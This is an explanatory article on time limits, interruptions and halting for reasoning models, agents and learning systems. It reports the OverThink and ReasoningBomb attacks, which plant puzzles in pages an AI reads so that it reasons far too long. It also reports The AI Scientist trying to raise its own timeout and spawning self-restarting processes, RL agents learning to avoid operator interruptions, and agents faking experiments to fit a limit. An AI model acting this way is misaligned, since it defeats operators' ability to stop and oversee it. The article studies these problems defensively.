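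Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. The right step varies between problems, and the student can't distinguish it from four other equally plausible steps. Training then teaches the student to spread the 70% evenly, giving each of the five steps 14%. Restating the fact is easy to learn and keeps its 30%. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable option, so the student restates the fact, ends up at nearly the same point and restates it again.

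Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in small models trained to find paths through a star-shaped graph. They also studied a real case where OpenThinker3-1.5B kept repeating how to put two letters in alphabetical order. When they gave the teacher model the text from just before the final loop, it continued from there and made progress.

In another loop, the student moved forward but made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake. A model that slightly prefers a wrong option the first time tends to prefer it again when a similar choice comes up, so its errors are not independent. Once the model starts repeating a sentence, each copy raises the probability it assigns to that sentence coming next, which leads to more repetition.

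A higher temperature gets the model out of most loops but doesn't correct the learning error. In the example, the student would now take the right step 14% of the time. If every other choice only wasted a step, it would need about seven tries on average, compared with 1.4 for the teacher. Likewise, in the experiments, the students rarely looped at high temperature, but their responses were still much longer than their teacher's. Duan and colleagues add that loops of repeating digits persisted even at a temperature of 1, and that high temperatures often make reasoning less accurate.

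### Recognising a stuck run

If software could predict early which runs would fail, it could stop them after a few hundred tokens. Oladri and colleagues tried to predict this from the model's internal activity during its first 50 to 300 tokens. Given one run that would finish and one that wouldn't, their best predictor identified them correctly about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictors that used only the text did slightly worse. Even with the best predictor, a rule that stopped most of the runs that would fail would also stop many that would finish.

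Recognising a loop that has already begun is much easier. Duan and colleagues trained simple classifiers to distinguish repeating from normal reasoning using the model's internal state, and the classifiers were right more than 99% of the time. There is also some warning before a loop of whole statements. The model first keeps returning to the same ideas in new words, with many sentences that start with "But" or "Wait", and only later repeats itself exactly. Duan and colleagues used a method that adds up small shifts in the internal state and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

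A detector that checks only for repeated text can flag correct output. For example, the decimal expansion of 1/7 repeats the digits 142857 forever, so a model asked for its first thousand digits should repeat itself.

Software that detects a loop could restart the run, as randomised solvers do. With greedy decoding, the model should produce the same text every time, but in practice it may not. When Oladri and colleagues reran their 200 problems with the same settings, the model finished 124 of them, up from 113. Tiny rounding differences in the hardware may explain this, since they can change one token and everything after it.

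### Forcing an answer or announcing the limit

When a model uses up its budget, the simplest response is to cut the text off. The user then gets an unfinished calculation, and a program that needs a number may get nothing it can parse.

A better fallback is to insert the end-of-reasoning marker and let the model answer from its reasoning so far. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) called this budget forcing in *s1*. They also lengthened the reasoning by blocking the marker and inserting the word "Wait". In one example, their model counted two r's in "raspberry" and tried to stop, but after "Wait" was inserted it counted again and found three.

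"s1: Simple test-time scaling" compared budget forcing with telling the model its limit in the prompt. The paper's model, s1-32B, worked on the 30 AIME problems from 2024, usually in five test runs with different limits.

| Method | Test runs within the limit | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing | 100% | 56.7% |
| Token limit in the prompt | 40% | 40.0% |
| Token limit in the prompt, plus budget forcing | 100% | 40.0% |
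| Step limit in the prompt | 60% | 36.7% |
| Trying again until a response is short enough | 100% | 40.0% |

The model couldn't reliably count its own tokens, even after being trained to. When the prompt limited the number of steps, the model took fewer but longer steps, so the total number of tokens barely changed. A limit that the model must enforce itself is a cooperative interrupt, and it fails in the same way as a stop flag that the program never checks.

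The scores are less conclusive. With 30 problems, 56.7% means 17 correct answers and 40% means 12. Budget forcing also got its best result by making the model reason longer. The model scored 50% without intervention and reached 56.7% only with added "Waits". Adding more eventually stopped helping, and too many sent the model into loops.

The last row of the table amounts to restarting with a fixed cutoff. Muennighoff and colleagues needed 655 tries on average to get a response under 3,500 tokens, which could take up to 2.3 million tokens in total. Surprisingly, accuracy fell as they raised the limit. They suspect that short responses come from runs that started correctly, while long ones contain mistakes and backtracking. Gomes and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the long runs of their puzzle solver.

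### What happens when someone interrupts

A budget fixed in advance is easier to handle than a user's sudden request for an answer. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) studied such interruptions in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, using mathematics and programming problems. They let each model finish its reasoning once, then cut the same reasoning at points from 10% to 90% of its length and made the model continue from there. The main results cover three open models with roughly 8 to 24 billion parameters, because most commercial services don't let outsiders intervene in the reasoning.

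When forced to stop reasoning, the models behaved almost like anytime algorithms, giving better answers the later they were stopped. But stopping them often didn't save time. On hard problems, an early stop could make the answer up to ten times as long as usual, because the model kept reasoning in the answer. Requiring a fixed answer format made answers in mathematics shorter but less accurate. It had little effect in programming, because the models could reason in code comments.

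A small model did its reasoning after its forced answer instead of before it. The model was asked for Caroline's age, given that Chris is four, Ben is two times older than Chris, and Caroline is three times older than Ben. Its forced answer was 12, but it then kept writing, worked through the problem step by step and arrived at the correct answer, 24. Software that took the first number as the answer would have got the wrong one.

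A timeout has to count everything a language model writes, not only its reasoning tokens. Oladri and colleagues report that on two easier sets of problems, their model needed only 256 reasoning tokens to reach 95% of its full accuracy. But their limit applied to the reasoning section, and the model could still write up to 10,000 tokens in all, so some of the missing reasoning may have moved into the answers.

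Wu and colleagues also tried a milder interrupt, a message asking the model to hurry. This worked well on easy problems. On hard ones, some models abandoned their reasoning within a few tokens and guessed, and accuracy fell by up to 30%. When the message came 90% of the way through, some models wrote more than they would have without it, because they used tokens reasoning about the request.

The third kind of interrupt changed the problem. In one programming task, the update said that scores ran from 1 to *y* instead of from 0 to *y*. The model's reasoning kept returning to the original wording and going back and forth between the two versions. Late updates reduced accuracy by as much as 60%. Adding a sentence in the model's voice, saying that it had verified the update, fixed this on easier mathematics and helped on harder tasks. The sentence would presumably also make the model more likely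 to accept a false update, so the software has to check an update's source before adding the sentence.

### Training a model to stop anywhere

Standard training rewards a model only for the answer it gives at the end of its reasoning, so the model never learns to make good use of unfinished work. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, changed the reward. During training, they cut each piece of reasoning at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, made the model answer four times from each part, and scored the answers. In the simplest version, the reward for the reasoning is the average

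*R* = (*r*₂₀₀₀ + *r*₄₀₀₀ + *r*₆₀₀₀ + *r*₈₀₀₀) / 4,

where each *r* is the share of correct answers at that point.

If one run finds the solution after 3,000 tokens and another after 7,000, standard training gives both a reward of 1. Averaging scores from four points in the text instead gives the first run (0 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.75 and the second 0.25, so the model learns to reach the solution sooner. Training can also use the four scores to find roughly where the solution appeared and reinforce that part of the text.

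Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 mathematics problems and tested it on five sets of problems. They measured accuracy at 32 token budgets, spaced 250 tokens apart.

| Training | Average over all budgets | At 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 39.8% | 45.6% |
| Standard | 43.0% | 50.7% |
| New method, rewarding only reasoning at 8,000 tokens | 44.9% | 52.7% |
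| New method, rewarding all four budgets equally | 46.0% | 52.5% |

The new method beat standard training by 3 points on average across budgets, and being ready to stop early did not reduce performance at the full length. But rewarding the reasoning at several budgets accounts for only about 1.1 of those points. The rest had already appeared in the third row, where the model still practised answering from unfinished reasoning and Qi and colleagues used a less noisy estimate of how much each part of the text had helped. Much of the benefit may therefore come from learning to answer well from unfinished reasoning.

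A model like this doesn't need to know its budget beforehand, so a service could stop many requests early when traffic is heavy and let requests run longer when it is light. The experiments covered mathematics, where software can check every answer during training, whereas a half-finished legal argument is harder to score.

### Inputs that prolong reasoning

An attacker can also deliberately make a model reason for too long. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hid puzzles in web pages and other material that a model reads while answering a user's question. The model worked on the puzzle, then answered the question correctly, so the user had no reason to suspect anything. The reasoning grew 46-fold on one set of questions and up to 17-fold in coding agents.

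In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short, natural-looking prompts that make other models reason for a long time. Models generated six to seven times as many tokens in response to these prompts as to ordinary ones, and filters rarely caught them. In a simulated service with a cap of about 32,000 tokens per response, hostile prompts made up 10% of the traffic but used 64.3% of the computing time. This roughly halved the number of ordinary requests the service could handle.

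Those figures imply that a hostile request took about 16 times as much computing time as an ordinary one. If halving the cap halved the computing time of hostile requests without affecting the others, the hostile requests would still take 47% of the total computing time. A cap applies to difficult questions as well as attacks, so a lower one would also cut off some of the users who most need long reasoning. Providers can also limit each account's total computation, although an attacker can open several accounts.

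*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that slow down many kinds of AI. It distinguishes limits on the work that enters a computationally heavy stage from limits on the results that leave it. In a language model, a 500-token limit on the visible answer does not prevent 30,000 hidden reasoning tokens before it. The paper also points out that whether a slow computation makes the whole system fail depends on conditions such as how much spare time there is and what the fallback does with a late result.

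Anyone who can make a computation slow can choose when the fallback takes effect. Suppose a website uses a reasoning model to screen posts and publishes a post if the model hasn't answered within a minute. A spammer could get every post published by attaching a long puzzle to each one. Holding late posts for a human moderator would prevent this, but enough puzzles would leave the moderator with more posts than they could review.

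### Limits for agents that use tools

An agent is a program in which a language model acts through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. After each action, the model reads the result and chooses the next one. Even if the model always finishes its reasoning, it may keep choosing another action, and a token budget for each response doesn't limit the number of responses.

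Developers can limit an agent's steps, running time or spending, but each limit has a weakness. A limit of 50 steps stops an agent that keeps making small, useless edits, but a single step may start a program that runs all night. A time limit stops that program, but it also counts the hours an agent spends waiting for a slow test. A spending limit stops expensive reasoning but not a command that hangs and costs nothing. The limits also have to cover any helpers the agent starts. If an agent with a $10 limit can start 20 helpers with the same limit, the task can cost $210.

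A spending limit keeps an attacker's hidden puzzles from running up a large bill, but the puzzles can still stop the agent before it finishes its work. Kumar and colleagues give a price of $270 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5 Pro, one of the most expensive models. At that price, 5,000 tokens of reasoning cost $1.35, and 17 times as many cost about $23, which would exceed a $20 limit.

Loop detection compares each action and its result with earlier ones. If an agent has run the same command three times and received the same error each time, a fourth try is unlikely to help. But repetition is sometimes correct, as when an agent checks every minute whether a file has finished downloading. The detector can also miss a real loop if the error message includes the time of day, because every result then looks new.

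Measuring progress avoids some of these mistakes. For a programming task, the software could count how many automated tests pass and stop the agent if the number hasn't risen for an hour. But reorganising a large part of the code may break most of the tests for several hours before they pass again, so this rule would stop some of the most valuable work.

### When an hour no longer means failure

Limits that suited short tasks become a problem as agents take on longer ones. In May 2026, METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated one model's 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more, meaning that the model could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. The model's own running time may be much shorter, or longer if it has to wait for slow programs. But such tasks can involve hundreds of actions, so a limit of 50 steps could stop the model near the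 start.

Elapsed time is also a weaker sign of failure when tasks are longer. Suppose 10 of every 100 runs get stuck forever. On short tasks, perhaps only one of the 90 sound runs is still going after an hour, so 10 of the 11 runs stopped by a one-hour limit would be stuck. On long tasks, 60 of the 90 sound runs might still be going, so the same limit would stop 60 sound runs along with the 10 stuck ones.

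Raising the limit to a day would save that work, but each stuck run would then waste a day instead of an hour. A developer could set a separate limit for each type of task, based on how long successful runs have taken, and measure again whenever the model changes. A new type of task has no past runs to measure. The agent could estimate the time it needs, but a model that can't count its own tokens may estimate poorly.

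### Stopping in the middle of a change

When software cuts off a model that is solving a mathematics problem, the answer is lost. An agent that is cut off partway through a task may also leave a system in a worse state than if it had never started. Suppose an agent is renaming a column in a shop's customer database, and the time limit expires after it has changed the database and half of the programs that use it. The remaining programs still look for the old column name, so the shop can't take orders.

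Stopping an agent partway through its changes carries the same danger as killing a Java thread while a card is between two lists, and a private copy helps here too. The agent can work on a copy of the programs and the database, and the software can switch to the copy once everything passes its tests. If the limit expires first, the shop keeps running on the old version. The developer can also have the agent regularly save its work and a short note of its plan, so that a later run doesn't have to repeat eight hours of work.

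A two-stage limit gives the agent a chance to clean up before it is stopped. At 80% of the budget, the software sends a message telling the agent to finish or undo its current change, and at 100% it stops the agent. The warning could backfire, because some models in Wu and colleagues' tests gave up on careful work when asked to hurry. Those tests used single questions rather than agents, so they don't show whether an agent would rush a half-finished database change in the same way. A safer design uses ordinary software, rather than the model, to restore the last saved version when time runs out.

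Some actions can't be undone by restoring a saved state. If an agent is stopped after sending 300 of 500 invoices, restoring its files doesn't recall them, and a new run that starts from the beginning will bill 300 customers twice. The software can prevent the double billing by giving each invoice a number and having the mail system block any number it has already sent.

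## Learning systems that are cut off, and one that edited its time limit

Stopping a language-model agent at a time limit may leave its work in disarray, but it doesn't change the model. Stopping a system that is still learning can also change its later behavior. The system may learn to undervalue anything that takes a long time, or to avoid the places where people interrupt it.

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns which actions lead to more reward. Developers usually divide training into episodes. For example, the software might stop the agent after 1,000 steps and return it to a starting position to begin again. Without such a limit, a robot that got stuck in a corner could spend the rest of its training there.

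### When a time limit looks like an ending

The agent estimates the value of each state, meaning the total reward it can expect from there on, with later rewards discounted as in the Pac-Man experiments. Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it stays upright, and the discount is 0.99. If it never falls, being upright is worth

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

The agent can't wait forever to add up these rewards, so after each step it adds the reward it just received to the discounted value of the next state, and moves its old estimate towards the result. This shortcut, called bootstrapping, gives 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 for the upright robot. After a fall, no more rewards follow, so the agent counts only the last reward.

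The mistake is to treat the time limit like a fall. The last step before the cutoff is then valued at 1, although the robot was upright and could have kept going. Adding the discounted value of the next state gives the correct value of 100.

This mistake affects more than the last step, because the robot's sensors don't show the time. If every upright moment looks the same and episodes last 100 steps, one update in 100 pulls the estimate *V* towards 1, and the other 99 pull it towards 1 + 0.99*V*. The estimate settles where *V* = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × *V*, at about 50, half the true value. The problem can also get worse as the robot improves, because a robot that rarely falls reaches the time limit more often.

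The correction comes from Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish limits that developers impose only for training from limits that belong to the task, as in a game that lasts three minutes. The agent should keep bootstrapping when it reaches a training limit. If the limit belongs to the task, the agent should treat it as an ending and needs to know how much time is left.

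Pardo and colleagues compared these treatments in a small grid with a 50-point goal in one corner and a 20-point goal in the opposite corner. The agent lost 1 point for each move and none for standing still, and an episode ended after three steps.

| Treatment of the limit | What the agent learned to do |
|---|---|
| As an ending, with no information about time | Head for the nearest goal, even when it was too far away to reach |
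| As an ending, with the remaining time shown | Head for the nearest goal if there was time, otherwise stand still |
| As an interruption, with bootstrapping | Always head for the 50-point goal |

The first agent is wrong whether or not the world really ends after three steps. The second is right if it does, and the third is right if it doesn't.

Knowing the time also lets an agent take risks only when it has to. In another of their tests, a car is queuing nine places from its exit. Waiting moves it forward one place half the time. Overtaking works 80% of the time but causes a crash 10% of the time. With unlimited time, a car that always waits is sure to arrive, while one that always overtakes has a 35% chance. With nine steps left, always waiting succeeds about 0.2% of the time and always overtaking 13%. An agent that doesn't know how much time is left has to use the same mixture of waiting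 and overtaking throughout.

On standard tests with simulated robots, showing the learning system how much time remained often improved learning and made it more stable. A one-legged robot that earned points for distance also learned to throw itself forward just before the end of its 300 steps, because falling after the limit didn't reduce its score. This would be a problem in a real robot, which would still have to get up after the fall.

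With bootstrapping, the same one-legged robot trained on episodes of a few hundred steps and then hopped for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another test, an agent controlled a ball that had to push a cube to a series of targets. It trained for only 50 steps at a time, usually enough to reach one target. When tested over 1,000 steps, the agent with bootstrapping reached far more targets than one that had treated the time limit as the end of the task.

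Bootstrapping also fixed a problem with experience replay, in which an agent stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly. Earlier researchers had found that a large store could slow learning badly. When Pardo and colleagues repeated one of those experiments with bootstrapping at the time limit, the size of the store hardly mattered. They attribute the slowdown to old records containing timeouts that reflect how the agent used to behave.

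The correction is only as accurate as the agent's estimate of the next state's value. If every episode starts in the same place and ends before the agent gets far, its estimates for distant states are guesses, so Pardo and colleagues recommend varied starting positions. The mistake is often harmless, however. For example, with a discount of 0.9 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the upright robot's estimate would be 9.91 instead of 10.

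Gym, a common training library that Pardo and colleagues used for their experiments, originally gave a single signal, "done", for both kinds of ending. Since 2022, Gym and its successor, Gymnasium, have given two signals, "terminated" when the task itself has ended and "truncated" when a time limit or another outside rule has stopped it. A programmer who merges the two signals in the learning program brings back the old error, and no warning appears.

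### What a cutoff hides

A short test can reward behaviour that works only until the test ends. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such surprises, describes an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which an evolutionary program designed a circuit that was supposed to oscillate 25,000 times a second. The program scored each circuit over 2 milliseconds, enough for 50 oscillations. One circuit got a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was amplifying radio waves from nearby computers instead of oscillating by itself, and those waves happened to be steady enough for 2 milliseconds.

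A cutoff can also keep a learner from discovering something that works. Simulated walking robots usually restart when their torso drops below a set height. This saves computation and prevents the thrashing after a fall from lowering the score for the good steps before it. Batra and colleagues removed this rule while searching for as many different ways of moving as possible. According to their account in the same collection, the robot immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, its feet barely touching the ground. The usual cutoff would have ended each of these episodes at the fall.

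### Interruptions that teach the wrong lesson

People also interrupt learning systems at irregular times, for instance when a robot is about to damage something. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or do the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down and carries it indoors to keep it dry. If a completed trip outside earns 1 point and the same time spent sorting earns 0.6, trips are the better choice. But if half the trips end early and earn nothing, they average 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside, which its owner didn't intend.

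Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't change what it eventually learns to do when left alone. It should learn to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

Whether an agent meets this standard can depend on one term in its learning rule. One version of the warehouse uses the numbers from another of their examples, with a discount of 0.5. Indoors, the robot can sort boxes for 0.9 points or go out to the yard for 1 point. In the yard, it can bring in a box for 1 point or come back empty-handed for 0 points. If nobody interrupts it, the robot should go out, because going out is worth 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, while sorting once before going out is worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9.

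Now suppose that half the time, an operator presses a button that makes the robot come back from the yard empty-handed. Two common learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, respond differently. Both estimate the value of each action in each state and update the value of going out once the robot is in the yard.

Q-learning adds the discounted value of the best action available in the yard, whether or not the robot takes it. Bringing in a box is worth 2, so the value of going out stays at 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.

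Sarsa adds the discounted value of the action the robot takes next. Half the time the robot brings in a box, worth 2, and half the time it comes back empty-handed, worth 1. The value of going out therefore falls to 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, below the 1.9 for sorting. The robot starts to stay indoors, and its estimates settle at the values in the last row.

| Learning method | Value of going out | Value of sorting | Choice |
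|---|---|---|---|
| Either method, no interruptions | 2.0 | 1.9 | Go out |
| Q-learning, interrupted half the time | 2.0 | 1.9 | Go out |
| Sarsa, interrupted half the time | 1.7 | 1.8 | Sort |

With these numbers, a robot trained with Sarsa switches to sorting once the operator interrupts more than 30% of its visits to the yard, so it learns to avoid the only place where the button has an effect.

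Sarsa is easy to repair. When the operator interrupts, the program can update its estimate with an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the action the button forced. Orseau and Armstrong prove that this version is safely interruptible.

Q-learning passes only if the software records the interruption as an action. If the software records that the robot came back empty-handed, Q-learning correctly lowers the value of coming back empty-handed. But if the software records that the robot tried to bring in a box and got nothing, Q-learning lowers the value of bringing in boxes and ends up with the same 1.7 and 1.8 as Sarsa. Orseau and Armstrong therefore treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, so that the agent doesn't mistake it for a fact about the yard.

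An agent can also learn to seek interruptions if whatever takes over does better than the agent would. Dharna and colleagues also describe an early version of a StarCraft II training environment in which learning programs controlled small armies. The programs' rewards rose steadily, and the researchers training them thought it was going well until they watched some games. The programs had learned to leave the area in which they had control, and the game's built-in AI then took over and won the battles. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer stepped in.

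### What the guarantee requires

The proofs for Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa assume a finite number of states, bounded rewards, and a way to get from any state to any other. They also assume that the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace and that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, though less and less often.

That last requirement conflicts with always obeying the button. If the operator called the robot back on every visit to the yard, and the robot always obeyed, it would never bring in a box or learn what that is worth. So Orseau and Armstrong let the agent ignore the button with a small probability that shrinks towards zero. In one of their schedules, the agent obeys at step *t* with probability 1 − *c*/log(*t*), where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. With *c* = 1 and natural logarithms, it still ignores about 7% of presses after a million steps and about 3.6%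 after a trillion. A smaller *c* makes the agent more obedient but slows its exploration.

A robot at the edge of a cliff should obey every interruption. If the operator interrupts only some visits to a state, the robot can do this and still explore during the other visits, but it shouldn't explore the edge of a cliff. The designers could let it learn about such places in a simulator instead.

The guarantee also covers only the robot's long-run behavior, not its first week. And an agent that ignores interruptions when it learns has no reason to keep the button working, so the robot would take the shortest route to the yard even if doing so damaged the button's cable.

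Orseau and Armstrong prove a similar result for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate. The result counters the worry that any sufficiently intelligent agent would resist being switched off, although no real computer could run this agent. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the approach works for policy search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of deriving it from a table of values. Developers now use such methods to train language models, so the proofs don't cover those models.

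Regular shutdowns are another open problem. If a robot always stops at 2 a.m. for an hour, its owner will want it to put down its load at 1:59. A safely interruptible robot acts as if it would never be stopped, so it has no reason to prepare. An agent that sees the remaining time could prepare, but it might also learn to do as much as possible before 2 a.m. and leave a mess, like the robot that threw itself over the finishing line. Making its reward depend partly on the state of the warehouse at shutdown would help.

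### Two cars on a narrow road

An agent can also learn from interruptions to other agents. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Adam sits in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars learn from rewards for driving fast and small penalties for getting too close to the car in front.

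Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down. But when Bob's car is very close behind, Adam is afraid of a collision and doesn't brake. Bob's car therefore earns more by following too closely, even with the penalty. One day there is snow on the road and Adam needs to slow down before a bend. His brake still works perfectly, but he doesn't dare use it because Bob's car is too close behind for him to brake safely.

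Bob never interrupts his own car, so making each car safely interruptible by itself doesn't solve the problem. El Mhamdi and colleagues also couldn't reuse the earlier definition, which compares an agent with the best possible behaviour. With several learners, what is best for one depends on what the others do, and their behaviour may never stabilise. The new definition instead requires that, in any single update, an agent given the same situation, actions and current estimates should learn the same thing however likely interruptions are. The agents must also keep exploring.

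Q-learning meets this definition if every agent sees what all the others do and learns a value for each combination of actions. Bob's car then learns what happens when it follows closely and Adam's car brakes, separately from what happens when Adam's car drives on. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten cars with five actions each have 5^10, or nearly ten million, combinations in every situation.

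Agents that record only their own actions fail even in very simple games. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match. The second would choose 0, but an operator forces it to choose 1 in nine rounds out of ten. The first agent then learns to choose 1, because the operator's interventions mean that 0 earns a point only a tenth of the time.

El Mhamdi and colleagues propose telling every agent after each step whether anyone was interrupted, and leaving the interrupted steps out of the learning. This works in their model because whether an interruption happens doesn't depend on how the step turns out. But real operators often react to the outcome. If Adam takes over whenever his car starts to skid, the software leaves out every skid, and the car learns to treat ice as safe.

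Even when the conditions hold, interruptions can change the result. They make the agents visit some situations more often than others, so if the cars could settle into several stable patterns of driving, the interruptions may make one of them more likely. The proofs also assume that each agent keeps a table of values. El Mhamdi and colleagues expect that a neural network might give too much weight to the situations that interruptions lead to, and they suggest training it more often on steps far from any interruption.

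### The AI Scientist's time limit

The learners in the warehouse and car examples could avoid a stop only by changing where they went or how they drove, but a system that writes and runs code may be able to change the timer.

In 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners released The AI Scientist, a system that uses language models to carry out small machine-learning projects. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system proposes an idea, edits a starting program to test it, runs the experiments and writes a paper, all for less than $15. A coding assistant called Aider makes the edits. If an experiment fails or takes too long, the software returns the error to Aider, which can change the code and try again up to four times.

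Lu and colleagues report that when experiments exceeded the time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, it added a command that made the program restart itself, and the number of running processes grew until someone stepped in. In a third, it saved a copy of its model after every update and used nearly a terabyte of storage. They note that bypassing an experimenter's limits could matter for AI safety, and recommend running the system in a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what a program can reach, though their own version had very little sandboxing.

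Sakana AI mentioned the system "modifying and launching its own execution script" in its announcement. The LessWrong post *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* treated the incidents as a harmless early example of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals tend to acquire resources and remove restrictions because doing so helps with almost any goal.

In the comments, a user called nostalgebraist gave a less dramatic explanation. In a screenshot, the system reports that a run timed out after 7,200 seconds (two hours) and proposes increasing the limit in experiment.py, the file that Aider had been told to edit. A separate program ran the experiments, and the system couldn't change it in the released version. nostalgebraist concluded that the limit had been inside the experiment, next to the training code, and that nothing in the released prompts or code marked it as fixed,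 which would mean that there was no sandbox and that the system broke no known rule.

Another commenter compared the system to a junior engineer who gets a failing test to pass by giving it more time. Such an engineer usually misunderstands the test's purpose and isn't trying to deceive anyone. But the commenter added that the result still isn't what people wanted.

Given the explanation in the comments, the incident is weak evidence that the model was seeking resources. The system received a timeout in the same way as a bug, had permission to edit the file, and could make the error message go away by raising the limit. This argument depends on the released code, which differs from the version in the screenshot. nostalgebraist acknowledged that the original version might have contained a warning about the limit, and had asked the developers to clarify.

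Under either explanation, the system treated the time limit as something it could adjust, although Lu and colleagues had meant it as a restriction. They write that the system "attempted" to extend the limit, so it is unclear whether any experiment actually ran longer. To learn more about the system's reasons, someone could state clearly that the limit is fixed, leave it editable, and count how often the system changes it anyway.

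Later descriptions haven't settled the matter. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a paper on the same project, repeats the report about time limits almost word for word, so it may not describe any new cases. It still reports minimal sandboxing. Dharna and colleagues, who include two of the original researchers, write that the system edited its own execution scripts, which conflicts with nostalgebraist's explanation. METR reported in 2025 that a newer model had tampered with the timing in one of its tests.

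Sakana AI says the first version of The AI Scientist started from a code template, whereas the second could investigate any broadly defined topic in AI research. The more of its own code a system writes, the less its developers can rely on a limit placed inside that code.

### Where to put the clock

A time limit should be kept where the timed system can't change it. The StarCraft tournament's software works this way when it counts a bot's slow frames, and so does an operating system that ends a process. For an agent that edits files and runs commands, the designer has to protect the number that sets the limit, the program that reads the clock, the command that stops the run and the record of time already used. If any of these is in a folder that the agent can change, the agent can remove the limit by accident. For example, it might delete a line that it doesn't recognise while tidying up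 a settings file.

Copies of an experiment can multiply its time limit, just as helpers can multiply an agent's spending limit. For example, an experiment with a two-hour limit might launch a copy of itself after an hour and 59 minutes. If each copy gets a new two-hour limit and does the same, the work can go on forever without anyone editing the timer. The AI Scientist's self-starting program shows that this can happen without any plan to avoid the limit. Running the experiment in a container, a closed environment that the operating system can shut down as a whole, lets the timer stop the copies along with the original.

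Even without copies, one experiment could take up to ten hours, because each run could last two hours and The AI Scientist could make four further attempts. It could run up to five experiments for each idea, so it could spend 50 hours on one idea without exceeding the limit on each run.

*CodeScientist* (2025) describes a similar research system with an outside timer. The user sets a maximum running time for a container, 7,200 seconds in the published instructions. The instructions also tell the model about this limit and tell it to use less data to stay within the limit and to say that it did so. That removes the misunderstanding that nostalgebraist suspected. Even if the model ignores the instructions, the container stops any experiment that exceeds the limit, and the system can still use the files saved by then.

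If every task has the same two-hour limit, a quick test that hangs can waste the full two hours. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) presents a system in which the coding agent adjusts its own timeout up to a fixed ceiling. It could allow ten minutes for a quick test and the full two hours for a large statistical model. If the agent badly overestimates the time a task needs, the ceiling limits the waste. An agent that needs more time than the ceiling allows should be able to request it from a person or a separate program.

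An agent that can't change its time limit can still change the experiment to fit. It can use half the data, which is usually acceptable if the report mentions it, or it can skip the slow part and make up the result. CodeScientist's instructions warn the model against faking a procedure that it isn't sure how to carry out, and describe this as a common error. A tight time limit gives the model another reason to fake one. The container would not detect this, because a faked experiment finishes well within two hours. Someone has to check what the experiment actually did, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit the records used for that check either.

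## A proposal to build AI that always halts

A time limit restricts how long a program runs, but not what it does in that time. A stricter safeguard would run a program only after checking that it is harmless. No such check works for every program, and some computer scientists conclude that nobody could reliably contain a very capable AI. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) instead propose building AI that is certain to halt, which they say would also make the AI's other properties possible to check.

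### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, from 1953, is about what programs compute, such as whether a program ever prints a password. If some programs have a property of this kind and others don't, no single method can tell correctly for every program whether it has that property. The theorem doesn't cover features of the code itself, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which a computer can check by counting.

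The proof turns a test for the property into a test for halting. Suppose the property is printing "hello" when given the number 7, and *M* is a program that may not halt. A programmer can write a new program that runs *M*, ignores the result, and then prints "hello". The new program has the property if and only if *M* halts, so a test that worked for every program would solve the halting problem. For other properties, the programmer replaces the last step with a program that has the property. If a program that never answers already has the property, the programmer instead uses one that lacks it.

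As with halting, running a program can confirm only one of the two possible answers to such a question. *Rice's theorem*, an explainer on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the example of finding out whether a program produces an answer for at least one input. A computer can run the program on all inputs in parallel, giving each a few steps at a time. If some input leads to an answer, the computer will eventually find it, but if none does, the search never ends.

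### Harm as a halting problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this construction to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds. They imagine two functions, Harm and Control. Harm determines whether running a given program on a given input would harm people. Control blocks the program if so and lets it run otherwise.

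To show that Harm can't exist, Alfonseca and colleagues describe a program that first runs another program, *T*, and then a routine called HarmHumans. *T* has no contact with the outside world and can't hurt anyone, so the whole program harms people if and only if *T* halts. For example, *T* could search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes. To answer, Harm would then have to settle Goldbach's conjecture. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program, including ones like this, and conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

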